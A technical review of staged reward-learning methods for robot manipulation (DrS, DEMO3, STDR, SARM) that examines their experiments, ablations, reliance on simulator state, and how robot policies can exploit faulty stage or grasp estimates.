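Two earlier reward-learning methods had no success. One of them, VICE-RAQ, could query the simulator's success test without limit instead of asking a person, but it failed in the first phase, on the training objects, so it had no useful reward to pass on. Mu and colleagues suggest that nearly every early state is far from success and therefore gets a similarly low reward.

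The comparison is uneven because DrS had stage indicators and VICE-RAQ did not. However, a version of DrS without stages also learned to handle the training objects, so the indicators can't account for the whole difference. DrS probably benefited from labelling entire attempts. It counts a good approach to the cube as positive data if the attempt later succeeds, while VICE-RAQ treats the same approach as a failure because the task is not yet done.

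The other method was ORIL, from *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Zolna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020). In the comparison, its classifier learned from a fixed dataset to separate states in successful attempts from states in random ones. Mu and colleagues attribute its failure to exploitation. They say the classifier fits the recorded data too closely, so a policy that explores freely can find states where the classifier's output is wrong.

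That explanation is plausible, but a score of zero doesn't show which errors the policies found or whether the reward gave too little guidance. ORIL was designed for a setting in which both the reward and the policy are learned from recorded data and the policy never explores. In that setting, it was competitive with methods that used the true reward. The score of zero therefore applies to using such a classifier to train a policy that explores and can find the classifier's errors.

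### Which parts of DrS matter

Mu and colleagues removed parts of DrS on the pick-and-place task to find out what makes the reward reusable. One variant dropped the stages and used a single success-or-failure discriminator. Another learned a GAIL reward on the training objects, then added it to the semi-sparse reward for the test objects with several weightings.

| Reward | Learns to handle the training objects | Trains new policies on the test objects |
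|---|---|---|
| DrS | Yes | Yes |
| DrS without stages | Yes | No |
| GAIL plus the semi-sparse reward | Yes | No |

The GAIL result fits the argument that its discriminator ends up outputting one half everywhere. A reward that is the same everywhere would leave a new policy with only the semi-sparse reward for guidance. DrS without stages also fails, even though its labels avoid that problem, so separating success from failure does not seem to be enough to produce a reusable reward in a long task.

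Shorter tasks may not need stages. With a single discriminator, DrS learned a reward for navigating between rooms on a small grid map, and the reward could be reused on a test map where the two gates were in different places. DrS also worked for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, after Mu and colleagues multiplied the damping of its front leg joints by 1.5.

Having stages matters more than exactly how the task is divided. With two stages instead of three, DrS could still train policies on the test objects, but more slowly. Keeping "everything is at rest" as a separate stage worked slightly better than keeping the grasp separate, perhaps because stopping at the right moment is hard to learn without a separate reward.

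Mu and colleagues also loosened the "object placed" check from 2.5 centimetres to 5 and then 10. Training was about equally efficient with all three thresholds. The final success test didn't change, so a policy still had to bring the object within 2.5 centimetres to earn the highest reward.

This is evidence that a designer doesn't have to tune the thresholds carefully, but not that DrS tolerates false positives in general. A policy rewarded for bringing an object to within 8 centimetres of the goal is still making progress towards success. A policy rewarded when the gripper touches a cube too lightly to lift it, or only appears on camera to be holding it, may not be. None of the variants tested an indicator with that kind of error.

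The last variant replaced the formula with the sum of all the discriminators' scores, Σ tanh(*D*ₖ(*s*′)), and policies did much worse. Mu and colleagues conclude that the reward should focus on the current stage. The sum also leaves out the simulator's stage number, *k*, so only the discriminators' scores indicate how far the robot has got. A later stage is then not guaranteed to earn more reward than an earlier one, and the discriminator for a later stage can mistakenly add reward before the robot has grasped anything. The poor result suggests that much of the reliability of DrS comes from the stage number, although the experiment both removed that number and added the other stages' scores.

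In a separate experiment, Mu and colleagues continued training the policy left over from the first phase on the test objects, instead of training a new one from scratch. They compared the DrS reward, the hand-written reward and the semi-sparse reward. All three improved the policy quickly, and DrS gave the best final result, slightly ahead of the hand-written reward. Results with the semi-sparse reward varied widely between runs. A dense reward is therefore still useful when the policy already has some skill.

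### How much work it saves

For the cabinet door, Mu and colleagues report that the stage indicators take seven lines of code, compared with more than 100 for the hand-written reward. The indicators require choosing one setting, the maximum contact angle in the grasp check, instead of more than 20.

The line count exaggerates the difference. The hand-written listing's 126 lines include blank lines, comments and the code that works out good gripper angles. The seven lines call a grasp check that ManiSkill's developers had already written, and the door test comes from the task's existing success condition. The number of settings is a better measure, because most of the work in writing a reward is adjusting them and retraining. The threshold experiment supports the claim on this point.

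The comparison leaves out the effort of collecting demonstrations. All of them came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The door demonstrations required a policy that could open doors, and training it presumably took a working reward, perhaps the hand-written one. A person could instead record demonstrations by steering the robot, but recording 200 would take a while.

DrS therefore saves work for a designer who adds objects or tasks to a simulator that already has success tests, a grasp check and demonstrations, but it saves less for one who starts without them. The designer still has to notice when the indicators reward the wrong behavior, as they did with the kicked doors, because DrS cannot detect this.

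Mu and colleagues suggest that language models could help with the remaining work. When they asked ChatGPT to divide their tasks into stages, it proposed stages very close to their own. Language models can also write the indicators as code, which would save the designer time. But the code would still read privileged state, so it would not help on a real robot.

### Getting the stage number on a real robot

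Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the need for stage indicators makes DrS inconvenient for training on hardware, and list possible substitutes. Touch sensors could detect the grasp. The robot's joint angles, a camera tracker or a vision-language model could show whether the object is at the goal. They also suggest finding the moments in recorded attempts where one stage ends and the next begins, then training a classifier to recognise them, which would make it a stage estimator.

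DrS tested none of these alternatives, and each introduces errors that the simulator's checks don't have. For example, even the best vision-language model in FailBench often misjudged whether an attempt had succeeded. In DrS, such errors would affect *k*, where each false positive can add as much as 5/3 to the reward per step and put a whole attempt in the wrong training data.

A person can instead watch the robot and supply the current stage number. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) did this for DrS in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, using a real arm that had to attach a leg to a small tabletop. The stages include picking up the tabletop, pushing it into a corner, picking up the leg, inserting it and screwing it in. The policies learned first from 300 demonstrations scored by the reward and then from 150 episodes of practice.

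With DrS, practice raised the average number of completed stages from 1.05 to 1.10. With REDS, the method Kim and colleagues proposed, it rose from 1.10 to 2.45. Correct stage numbers were not enough to make DrS useful here because its reward was sparse within each stage, as a plot of one attempt shows. The policy therefore had little to follow from one stage to the next.

The test put DrS at a disadvantage, though. To avoid unsafe movements and a long training run, Kim and colleagues trained its discriminators only on recorded successes and failures. This removed the step in which DrS learns from the policy's new attempts and made the method closer to ORIL. With a fixed set of recordings, a discriminator may also separate successes from failures almost perfectly, which would push tanh to its flat ends and produce the sparse rewards in the plot. Kim and colleagues also used their own reimplementation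 of DrS, adapted to camera images. The results are averages over 20 trials, which is enough to make the advantage of REDS convincing but not to show that DrS improved at all.

In simulation, Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on eight Meta-World tasks. REDS again did better, although DrS took the current stage from the environment and REDS had to infer it from recent camera images.

REDS learns to identify the stage from demonstrations in which every frame carries a stage label. Trained only on expert demonstrations, it identified the stage with 94% precision on new expert attempts but only 71% on attempts by a policy still in training. Further training on a policy's imperfect attempts raised the 71% to 91%. A stage estimator trained only on expert demonstrations is therefore less reliable on the clumsy attempts it has to score early in training. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling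 for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also recognises the stage from video instead of taking it from the simulator.

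## DEMO3: camera input with stage labels from the simulator

In most of the DrS experiments, the discriminators take the simulator's exact state as input. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to camera images under the name DEMO3. Mu and Su worked on both methods. As in DrS, the reward is the stage number plus a term between −1/3 and 1/3 from that stage's discriminator. DEMO3 drops the second phase of DrS, which freezes the learned reward and trains new policies on it. Instead, DEMO3 learns a separate reward for each policy while training that policy.

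### What the cameras supply and what the simulator supplies

López Escoriza and colleagues write that they assume no access to privileged information, such as the configuration of objects. This is true of the inputs. The policy and the discriminators work from camera images, plus the robot's own joint readings in three of the four groups of tasks. But the same paragraph of the paper defines the reward as a function that maps each state to its stage, and the simulator computes that function. These are some of the tests it uses:

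| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Cube (ManiSkill) | Cube A grabbed | Cube A above cube B | Cube A stacked on cube B |
| Peg Insertion (ManiSkill) | Peg grabbed | Peg aligned with hole | Peg inserted in hole |
| Place Apple (ManiSkill, humanoid) | Apple grabbed | Apple above bowl | Apple inside bowl |
| Stick Push (Meta-World) | Stick grabbed | None | Object pushed to goal |

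"Peg aligned with hole" depends on the poses of both the peg and the hole. ManiSkill changes the peg's position and angle and the hole's size between episodes, so a real robot would have to measure all of this each time. The slides for the team's conference talk, *DEMO³*, describe the method more accurately as learning "from only images and sparse rewards".

The demonstrations also depend on privileged state. To produce them, López Escoriza and colleagues first trained another policy on exact simulator state with a dense reward, then recorded camera images while it did the task. They conclude that a few demonstrations can replace an elaborate dense reward, but in these experiments every demonstration came from a policy that had needed one. They did not test the alternative of having a person steer the robot, though they cite earlier work in which the source of the demonstrations made little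 difference.

### Learning the reward, the policy and a world model together

DEMO3 builds on TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a world model, which is a set of networks that predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action. It chooses each movement as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the current images and joint readings into 512 numbers.
2. A dynamics network predicts how those numbers will change after a possible action.
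3. Two more networks predict the reward for that action and the total reward that will follow.
4. A planner compares many sequences of actions in this way and carries out the start of the best one.

The encoder and the policy first learn to copy the demonstrations. The robot then practises in the simulator, and half of the examples in every training batch come from the demonstrations and half from practice.

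The discriminators are as small as those in DrS and take the encoder's 512 numbers as input. Their errors count towards the same training loss as the world model's errors, so the encoder also learns to keep details that help predict whether the robot will reach the next stage. The discriminators add little computation. On robosuite, 100,000 steps of practice took 5.19 hours, against 4.84 for TD-MPC2 alone.

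The reward network predicts the whole reward, including the stage number, from the 512 numbers and an action. Rewards at different stages never overlap, so rounding a correct prediction to the nearest whole number gives the stage. A trained DEMO3 therefore contains a rough stage estimator that works from camera images, which the planner uses to compare possible futures. The paper does not measure the estimator's accuracy. During training, the simulator's stage labels help correct its mistakes. If the planner picks a movement because the model wrongly predicts a grasp, the simulator labels the result stage 0, and the world model is trained on that label. A real robot would need another source for these corrections.

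### Labelling each moment by what comes next

DrS gives every state in an attempt the same label, based on the highest stage that the attempt ever reached. DEMO3 labels each time step separately, using the highest stage reached from that moment onward:

*s*ₜ = max of *r*ₜ′ over all *t*′ ≥ *t*,

where *r*ₜ is the stage at time *t*. Each time step trains only the discriminator for its own stage. It is a positive example if *s*ₜ is greater than *r*ₜ, meaning that the robot later got further, and a negative example otherwise.

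For example, if the robot grasps a cube and then drops it in a six-step attempt, the stages might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Step | What happens | Stage | Highest stage from here on | DEMO3's label | DrS's label for stage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper approaches the cube | 0 | 1 | Positive for stage 0 | Positive |
| 2 | Fingers begin to close | 0 | 1 | Positive for stage 0 | Positive |
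| 3 | Gripper holds the cube | 1 | 1 | Negative for stage 1 | Positive |
| 4 | Grip starts to slip | 1 | 1 | Negative for stage 1 | Positive |
| 5 | Cube has fallen | 0 | 0 | Negative for stage 0 | Positive |
| 6 | Empty gripper drifts away | 0 | 0 | Negative for stage 0 | Positive |

The two rules differ most at steps 5 and 6, where the empty gripper drifts away from the fallen cube. DrS labels these steps as positive examples for leaving stage 0 because the attempt included an earlier grasp, while DEMO3 labels them as negative. If the robot had picked the cube up again at step 7, DEMO3 would also have labeled them as positive, which would be correct.

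DEMO3's labels still depend on what the policy did. If a cube lands within easy reach but the episode ends before the robot picks it up, the state counts as negative, just as it would if the cube had rolled off the table. Early in training, the policy rarely recovers, so many promising states will get negative labels.

A false positive from the grasp check also makes fewer labels wrong in DEMO3. In the earlier example, where the check has a 1% chance of wrongly passing at each of 100 steps, 63% of whole-attempt labels are wrong. With DEMO3's rule, about 37% are wrong, because a false grasp affects only the labels of earlier steps. But those steps led to the false grasp, so the discriminator still learns to reward the approach to it. A false positive makes the stage number in the reward just as wrong as in DrS.

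López Escoriza and colleagues did not train DEMO3 with whole-attempt labels for comparison, so only this kind of reasoning supports the claim that the new rule is better.

### Results on 16 simulated tasks

The experiments cover 16 tasks, all in simulation. Policies had up to 500,000 steps of practice, or 100,000 on robosuite.

| Group | Tasks | Tests per task, including success | Demonstrations per task | Policy input |
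|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, tabletop | 5 | 3 | 5 to 100 | Two cameras, joint readings |
| ManiSkill, humanoid | 2 | 3 | 5 | Two cameras, joint readings |
| Meta-World | 5 | 2 | 5 | One camera, joint readings |
| robosuite | 4 | 1 | 5 to 20 | Two cameras |

On the ManiSkill tabletop tasks, DEMO3 reached an average success rate of 75% after 500,000 steps, which López Escoriza and colleagues describe as 50% better than the next best method. These results are averaged over five training runs per task, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. It may somewhat overstate DEMO3's advantage, though, because the team used the smallest number of demonstrations with which the best-performing method could solve each task, and the other methods might need more.

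On robosuite, DEMO3 did about as well as LaNE, a method without stages that rewards a policy for exploring near the demonstrations, with nearness measured by a pretrained image network. The robosuite tasks have only a success test, so DEMO3 had no intermediate stages there either. Its lack of a clear lead on these tasks is consistent with the idea that much of its advantage comes from the stage tests. LaNE did much worse than DEMO3 on the other task groups and took about four times as long to train.

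López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 without its learned reward on the five tabletop tasks, keeping the copying phase and the heavy use of demonstrations. This version still did much better than plain TD-MPC2. Adding the learned reward helped most on long tasks such as Peg Insertion and Pick Place, where a policy can spend a long time in one stage. It also helped more when demonstrations were scarce. With only five demonstrations for Stack Cube and Peg Insertion, the full DEMO3 was the only version to make meaningful progress. DEMO3's lead over other methods on these tasks is therefore partly due to better use of demonstrations, not just to the discriminators.

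López Escoriza and colleagues also varied the number of stages on Stack Cube and Peg Insertion, comparing one, two and three stages with a hand-written dense reward. The dense reward led to the fastest learning, but DEMO3 was nearly as good with only two stages. They do not claim this for a single stage. Mu and colleagues had found that DrS also still worked when the stages were cut from three to two, but could not train new policies with one. A designer can apparently leave out a test that is hard to write, as long as at least one intermediate stage remains.

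### A reward that changes while the policy learns

In DEMO3 the reward changes throughout training because the discriminators keep learning from the policy's latest attempts. If a discriminator wrongly gives a high score to a pose where the policy gets stuck, this continued training corrects it, as in the first phase of DrS.

The drawback is that the reward changes as the policy learns. Suppose the gripper hovers just above the cube equally often in the demonstrations and in the policy's own attempts, and every demonstration goes on to a grasp. The best score for the discriminator to give that state then depends on how often the policy's attempts also go on to a grasp.

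| Share of the policy's attempts that go on to a grasp | Share of positive examples | Reward for hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.33 |

The scene is identical in every row, but its reward rises as the policy improves. Ten steps of hovering would earn about 0.7 in total at the second row and 3.3 at the last. The network that predicts future reward has learned the old totals, so the planner uses outdated predictions until the network catches up. The stage number for a given state stays fixed, so the reward for that state can change by less than 2/3. In VICE, the reward for success falls as the policy improves.

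*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes up this problem. With few demonstrations, it argues, a policy often reaches out-of-distribution states where the world model predicts badly, and a reward that keeps changing makes the effect of those errors worse. Its method, QUEST, makes three changes:

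- The policy earns an extra reward for exploring.
- Several dynamics networks make predictions side by side. The amount by which they disagree indicates how uncertain the model is, and the planner uses this to switch between exploring and pursuing the task.
- Training samples the rare moments when the robot moved up a stage more often.

These are all meant to help the policy cope with a changing reward and an unreliable model, but none of them keeps the reward fixed. Across 16 simulated tasks with 10 demonstrations each, QUEST did 17% better on average than earlier methods and up to 60% better on difficult tasks. Extra exploration could produce much of this substantial gain even if the changing reward did little harm. A more direct test would be to freeze the discriminators partway through training and see whether the policy then learned faster.

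QUEST's policies also performed five tasks on a real robot without further training there. López Escoriza and colleagues have not tried DEMO3 on hardware, but they expect it to transfer because a similar earlier method did. Such transfer shows that the camera policy can handle real images, but not that the reward could work outside the simulator, because a finished policy no longer needs the simulator's stage tests.

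A team that wants to keep training with real-robot data still needs a source for the stage number. *WoVR+* (2026) trains policies inside a world model. For a task with four stages, it uses a separate reward model for each stage, which judges images from three cameras. Practice on a stage starts from recorded moments when a robot entered it, taken from 100 reference attempts. The program can therefore identify the starting stage without measuring any object's pose, but it still needs a criterion for when the stage is complete.

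## STDR: recognising the stage from video

DrS and DEMO3 both take the stage number from the simulator at every time step. STDR (Stage-Transition Dense Reward), which Yang and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a network to infer the stage from camera images. They call this network a "stage discriminator", but it is a stage estimator because it outputs the current stage, unlike the stage discriminators in DrS.

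Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) had already recognised stages from video in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*. They split videos of door opening into steps by grouping similar frames, then trained a classifier for each step. A real robot arm started with a movement that opened the door about 10% of the time and, with the classifiers' output as its reward, learned to open it consistently. The classifier for the step where the hand works the handle was the weakest, and its output looked noisy or wrong in several test videos.

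*AVID* (Smith, Dhawan and colleagues, 2019) also trained one classifier per stage, for a real arm that learned to use a coffee machine and to fetch a cup from a drawer. When a classifier's output passed 0.8, the robot stopped until a person pressed a key to confirm or reject the stage. Rejected images became new examples of failure. The two tasks took 131 and 126 key presses. STDR has no person to confirm each stage, so its networks have to detect false positives.

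A reward can use images and still depend on the simulator for the stage. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) used a frozen pretrained image-text model to reward a simulated arm according to how well six camera views matched a text description, with separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping. A rule based on distances chose the description. They later replaced the rule with a small network that took the simulator's state, including the cube's pose, as input. In both versions the stage came from privileged state, as in DrS. Policies succeeded about 98% of the time with the network, 94% with the rule, and 0% with a single description for the whole task.

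### From expert videos to a stage number

STDR starts with 30 expert videos per task and turns them into a reward model in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3, receives a description of the task and evenly spaced frames from a video. It lists the stages, with the first and last frame of each.
2. A program discards malformed answers and fixes one number of stages, *K*, for the task, for example the most common count across several videos.
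3. Every frame gets the number of its stage, from 0 to *K* − 1, as a label.
4. A recurrent network, which processes the most recent frames in order, learns to predict the current stage.
5. A second network learns to estimate progress within the stage, from 0 at its first frame to 1 at its last.

The vision-language model has no further role once the labels exist. During reinforcement learning, only the smaller networks run.

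These labels are easy to produce and need no simulator state. The stage recogniser in *VLA-Corrector* (2026), which helps a robot recover from errors, instead learns from labels that a rule computes from privileged state. Those labels are more exact, but a team can't produce them for recordings of a real robot. Yang and colleagues argue that approximate boundaries are good enough because the estimator only has to learn the order of the stages. That is reasonable for most boundaries, but small errors matter more at the grasp. If "carrying" begins a few frames too early, the estimator learns to apply that label while the gripper is still closing.

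The videos also show only successful attempts. Whenever an expert's gripper closes on a cube and rises, the cube rises with it. The estimator can therefore label every training frame correctly from the arm's movement, without detecting whether anything is between the fingers. Kim and colleagues' stage estimator had a similar weakness, which they reduced by training it further on imperfect attempts. STDR's networks, however, stay fixed while the policy learns.

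For the progress network, Yang and colleagues borrowed a way to imitate failures from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A video of a robot picking up a cup, played backwards from the moment of the grasp, looks as if the robot reached for the cup and dropped it. A model trained on such clips learns to lower its progress estimate when the robot loses progress on the task.

Reversed clips probably help less in STDR. ReWiND's model processes a sequence of frames, so it can detect that a clip is running backwards. The formula for STDR's progress network takes a single frame, which looks the same in either direction. Reversed clips also can't show the most important grasp failure, in which an empty gripper moves to the goal while the cube stays on the table.

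### What the reward pays

At stage *k*, with estimated progress *p*, the reward is

*R* = *k*/*K* + *p*/*K*,

and it is 1 when the task succeeds. With four stages, the reward has these ranges:

| Stage | *k* | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the cube | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Grasp it | 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Carry it | 2 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Place it | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Task succeeded | – | 1 |

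None of the networks predicts success. The 1 for success presumably comes from the simulator's own success test, so part of the reward still depends on privileged state.

In STDR, the reward ranges of adjacent stages touch, whereas DrS leaves a gap of at least a third of a stage between them. An overestimate of progress in STDR can therefore earn as much as entering the next stage. In the last stage, a policy that stops just short of success can earn 1 per step, the same as for succeeding. If the episode ends at success, succeeding would reduce the total reward. The hand-written reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* avoids this problem by giving 5 for success and at most 4 otherwise.

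The formula also assumes that every attempt goes through the same stages in the same order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that STDR is less suitable for tasks whose steps can be swapped, such as opening a cupboard and switching on a light.

### Three safeguards

Two of STDR's safeguards deal with out-of-distribution states, and the first protects the stage number. Suppose the policy reaches a strange pose in which the arm blocks the camera, and the estimator labels it "placing". The policy could then earn at least 0.75 per step by holding that pose. To prevent this, STDR runs the recent frames through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, but does so poorly when they are unlike those it was trained to reproduce. When the rebuilding error passes a threshold, STDR sets the stage to 0, so the pose earns at most 0.25. Yang and colleagues also gave the autoencoder five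 short recordings of random movement per task as negative examples, to help it separate expert behavior from irrelevant behavior.

However, a good but unusual solution also looks unfamiliar. If the experts always grasp from above, a policy that learns to grasp from the side may fall back to stage 0 even while holding the cube.

The second safeguard protects the progress estimate, which could otherwise be high for a frame unlike any in the expert videos. STDR stores image features from those videos, along with the progress at each point. It then blends the network's estimate with the progress of the nearest stored example:

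*p* = *g* × (network's estimate) + (1 − *g*) × (nearest example's progress), with *g* = 1/(1 + exp(*κd*)).

The distance *d* measures how far the current features are from the expert ones, and the positive constant *κ* sets how quickly the network's weight falls with distance. Beyond a fixed distance, *p* is 0. If the network estimates 0.9, the nearest example has 0.3, and *κ* is 1, the result is 0.46 at a distance of 1 and 0.33 at a distance of 3. Yang and colleagues write that the network's estimate dominates close to the expert data, but in the printed formula its weight never exceeds one half, because a distance can't be negative. They may have measured *d* from a cut-off instead of from zero.

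The stored examples are also grouped by stage. If the estimator predicts the wrong stage, the nearest example comes from that stage, so this safeguard can't correct the error.

Both safeguards test whether a frame resembles the expert videos, and a near miss often does. A gripper closed just beside the cube may differ from a real grasp by only a few pixels. STDR therefore has a third safeguard, a small network called a grasp verifier that predicts from image features whether the grasp is stable. The stage can't advance past grasping until the verifier classifies the grasp as stable. Yang and colleagues use it only for tasks that need a grasp, and do not explain how they labelled its training examples.

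A method without a verifier has to rely on the overall image. In *MARVL*, for example, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) advance the stage when the camera image is similar enough to a picture of that stage's goal. They found that irrelevant movements often get small positive scores, which a policy can collect instead of making progress. They filter these out with a threshold set from the scores in the first 10,000 steps, but a near miss at the grasp could still score well above it.

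### Results on 14 simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested STDR on eight Meta-World tasks, three ManiSkill tasks and three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen. They trained policies from scratch four times per task with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

STDR did better on all 14 tasks than VIP and LIV, two rewards that use a pretrained network to measure how closely the current image matches a goal image. It also matched or beat the hand-written dense reward on several difficult Meta-World tasks, including Pick-Place and Stick-Push. The comparison with hand-written rewards is less informative in Franka Kitchen because it has no official dense rewards, and Yang and colleagues had to write their own.

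For ManiSkill, they also report the success rates of the best saved policies over 50 episodes.

| Method | PullCube | PushCube | PickCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.632 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Sparse reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIV | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| VIP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.060 |

Diffusion Policy imitates the same 30 demonstrations without any practice. Yang and colleagues present its low scores as evidence that STDR uses demonstrations more efficiently, but STDR's policies also practised extensively in the simulator and received its success signal.

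STDR matches the hand-written reward on pulling and pushing but falls 33 percentage points short of it on picking. The reported standard deviations are below 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be noise.

The obvious explanation is the grasp. According to a comment in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*, the gripper should pull the cube from behind and not grip it. PickCube requires the robot to lift the cube, and its hand-written reward counts movement towards the goal only while the simulator's contact-based grasp check passes. STDR has to judge from images whether the cube is grasped. The policy gets too little reward for carrying the cube if the verifier wrongly rejects good grasps, and gets that reward without holding the cube if the verifier accepts bad ones.

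However, STDR did well on Meta-World's Pick-Place, which also needs a grasp. PickCube differs from the pulling task in two other ways that could hurt an image-based reward.

The goal may not be visible in the images used for PickCube. It is a random point in the air, marked by a green sphere that the task's code puts on a list of hidden objects. According to ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.sapien_env*, these objects appear in images rendered for people but not in those from the robot's cameras. Yang and colleagues don't specify which images they used. If they used the robot's cameras, the progress network could not detect whether the cube was getting closer to the goal. In the pulling task, the target is visible on the table, always 20 centimetres from the cube's starting point in the same direction.

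Picking also requires more precision than pulling. A pulled cube has to be within 10 centimetres of the target's centre, but a picked cube has to be within 2.5 centimetres of the goal while the arm is still. A reward of up to 1 for almost succeeding gives little incentive to close that last distance.

The table can't separate these explanations. Replacing the verifier with the simulator's exact grasp check would be a good test. If grasp recognition is the whole problem, success should rise to about 0.96.

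### Removing parts of STDR

Yang and colleagues removed the grasp verifier on two Meta-World tasks, Pick-Place and Coffee-Push. The stage then advanced before the robot had a secure grip, an error they call "stage leakage". The robot often moved to the goal with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

Training would favor this because of the reward formula. Suppose a task has the four stages above and the estimator identifies the stage mainly from the gripper's position.

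| Behavior | Reward per step without verifier | Reward per step with a correct verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the cube and keeps trying to grasp it | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Moves the empty gripper towards the goal | 0.50 to 0.75 | At most 0.50 |
| Holds the empty gripper at the goal | 0.75 to 1 | At most 0.50 |
| Completes the task | 1 | 1 |

Without the verifier, a robot that has missed the cube gets more reward for going to the goal without it than for trying again. At the goal, it may get almost as much reward as a robot that succeeded, and grasping is much harder to learn than moving through empty space.

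A stage can also advance too early when a language model writes the test. In an example from *CoRAL* (2026), a robot has to push a cutting board partly over the edge of a table until it can grip the overhanging part. An incomplete condition lets the robot switch to picking when only a small part sticks out, so the gripper moves in before there is room for a stable grasp. A better condition, like STDR's verifier, tests what the next stage needs, which here is a minimum overhang and a board that has stopped sliding.

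STDR's verifier uses the same kind of evidence as the estimator it corrects, so one misleading view could cause errors in both. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a policy that relied on vision often detected a poor grasp only when the lift failed. *RoboReward* (2026) found that even advanced vision-language models trained on robot data can fail to detect whether a grasp is secure.

Joint readings would be a second source of information that is easy to obtain. Nakahara and colleagues report follow-up work on their recordings of a four-fingered hand. A detector judged after the lift whether the hand still held the object. With joint readings alone, it agreed with the reference labels 97.75% of the time, compared with 99.14% when it also had touch, sound and camera data. These figures are for a check after lifting, so they don't show how well joint readings would work at the moment of grasping.

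The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on simulated household tasks, often failed because the gripper closed without gripping anything. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the team's fix, a simple rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the training data. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. Yang and colleagues propose adding joint and touch data to STDR.

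STDR's experiments tested the two main parts of the reward separately on Window-Open and Button-Press. Policies trained with only the stage number learned more slowly and varied more between runs, though they eventually did well on Window-Open. Policies trained with only a progress estimate for the whole task had a lower final success rate. Both parts therefore contribute on these tasks, but neither task needs a grasp or has many steps.

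Yang and colleagues removed only the grasp verifier in their ablations, though they write that the ablations confirm the benefits of all three safeguards. It remains unknown whether policies would have exploited unfamiliar frames without the other two safeguards, or how often those safeguards penalised good behaviour.

### Scoring videos from a real arm

In the real-robot experiment, Yang and colleagues used STDR to score recorded videos and did not train a policy. For each task, they recorded 15 successful attempts with a Franka arm and a camera. They trained STDR on ten of these and tested it on the other five, plus several failed attempts.

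The reward rose steadily on successful attempts and stayed low on failures such as a dropped object. VIP and LIV gave those failures high scores, even after further training on the same ten videos. This shows that the stage estimator can learn from real images with very few examples. But the test videos came from the same setup as the training videos, and a robot in a recording can't change its behavior to get a higher score. In simulation, stage leakage caused problems when policies trained on the faulty reward.

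Yang and colleagues leave training on a physical robot to future work. Such training would also need a replacement for the simulator's success signal. In the ReWiND experiments, Zhang and colleagues had a person provide this signal. They considered declaring success whenever the estimated progress passed a threshold, but the range of the estimates varied too much between new tasks for one threshold to work.

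## SARM, SARM2 and RoboLongR: stage estimates for real-robot tasks

Simulators reproduce crumpled cloth poorly, and there is no direct measurement of how far a robot has got in folding a real T-shirt. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the stage estimator in *SARM* on recordings from a real two-armed robot, and used it mainly to choose which parts of human demonstrations a policy should copy. SARM2, RoboLongR and RARM also use their models to reward policies that practise on real robots, so those policies can exploit the models' errors.

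### Stage labels for a T-shirt

ReWiND's progress labels depend on elapsed time, so a frame 40% of the way through a demonstration gets 0.4. That works for picking up a cup. Flattening a shirt takes much longer on some attempts than on others, so the same flat shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

For SARM, people watched video from an overhead camera and marked where each stage began and ended. A program then computed the average share of the time each stage took and used these shares to set the progress value at every boundary.

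| Stage | Average share of the time | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

Within a stage, the label rises evenly with time, so a frame halfway through folding gets 0.625. The dataset had 500 demonstrations with these five stages and another 200 with eight finer stages.

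The model has two networks. The first predicts the stage from the opening frame of the attempt, eight more frames spaced one second apart, and the robot's joint readings. The second takes the same input plus the predicted stage, and estimates progress within that stage. If the first network outputs "fold" while the robot is still moving the shirt to the centre, the estimate of overall progress jumps from at most 0.10 to at least 0.35.

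Chen and colleagues left out demonstrations with serious mistakes, so the model was not trained on real failures. Instead, they used ReWiND's method of adding reversed frames to imitate lost progress. They then tested whether the model could classify 36 attempts by a real robot as success, partial success or failure. SARM classified 35 correctly, compared with 30 when trained without reversed frames and 27 for ReWiND. In one failed attempt, the robot crumpled a nearly folded shirt and put it in the corner where finished shirts go. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high score, but SARM did not.

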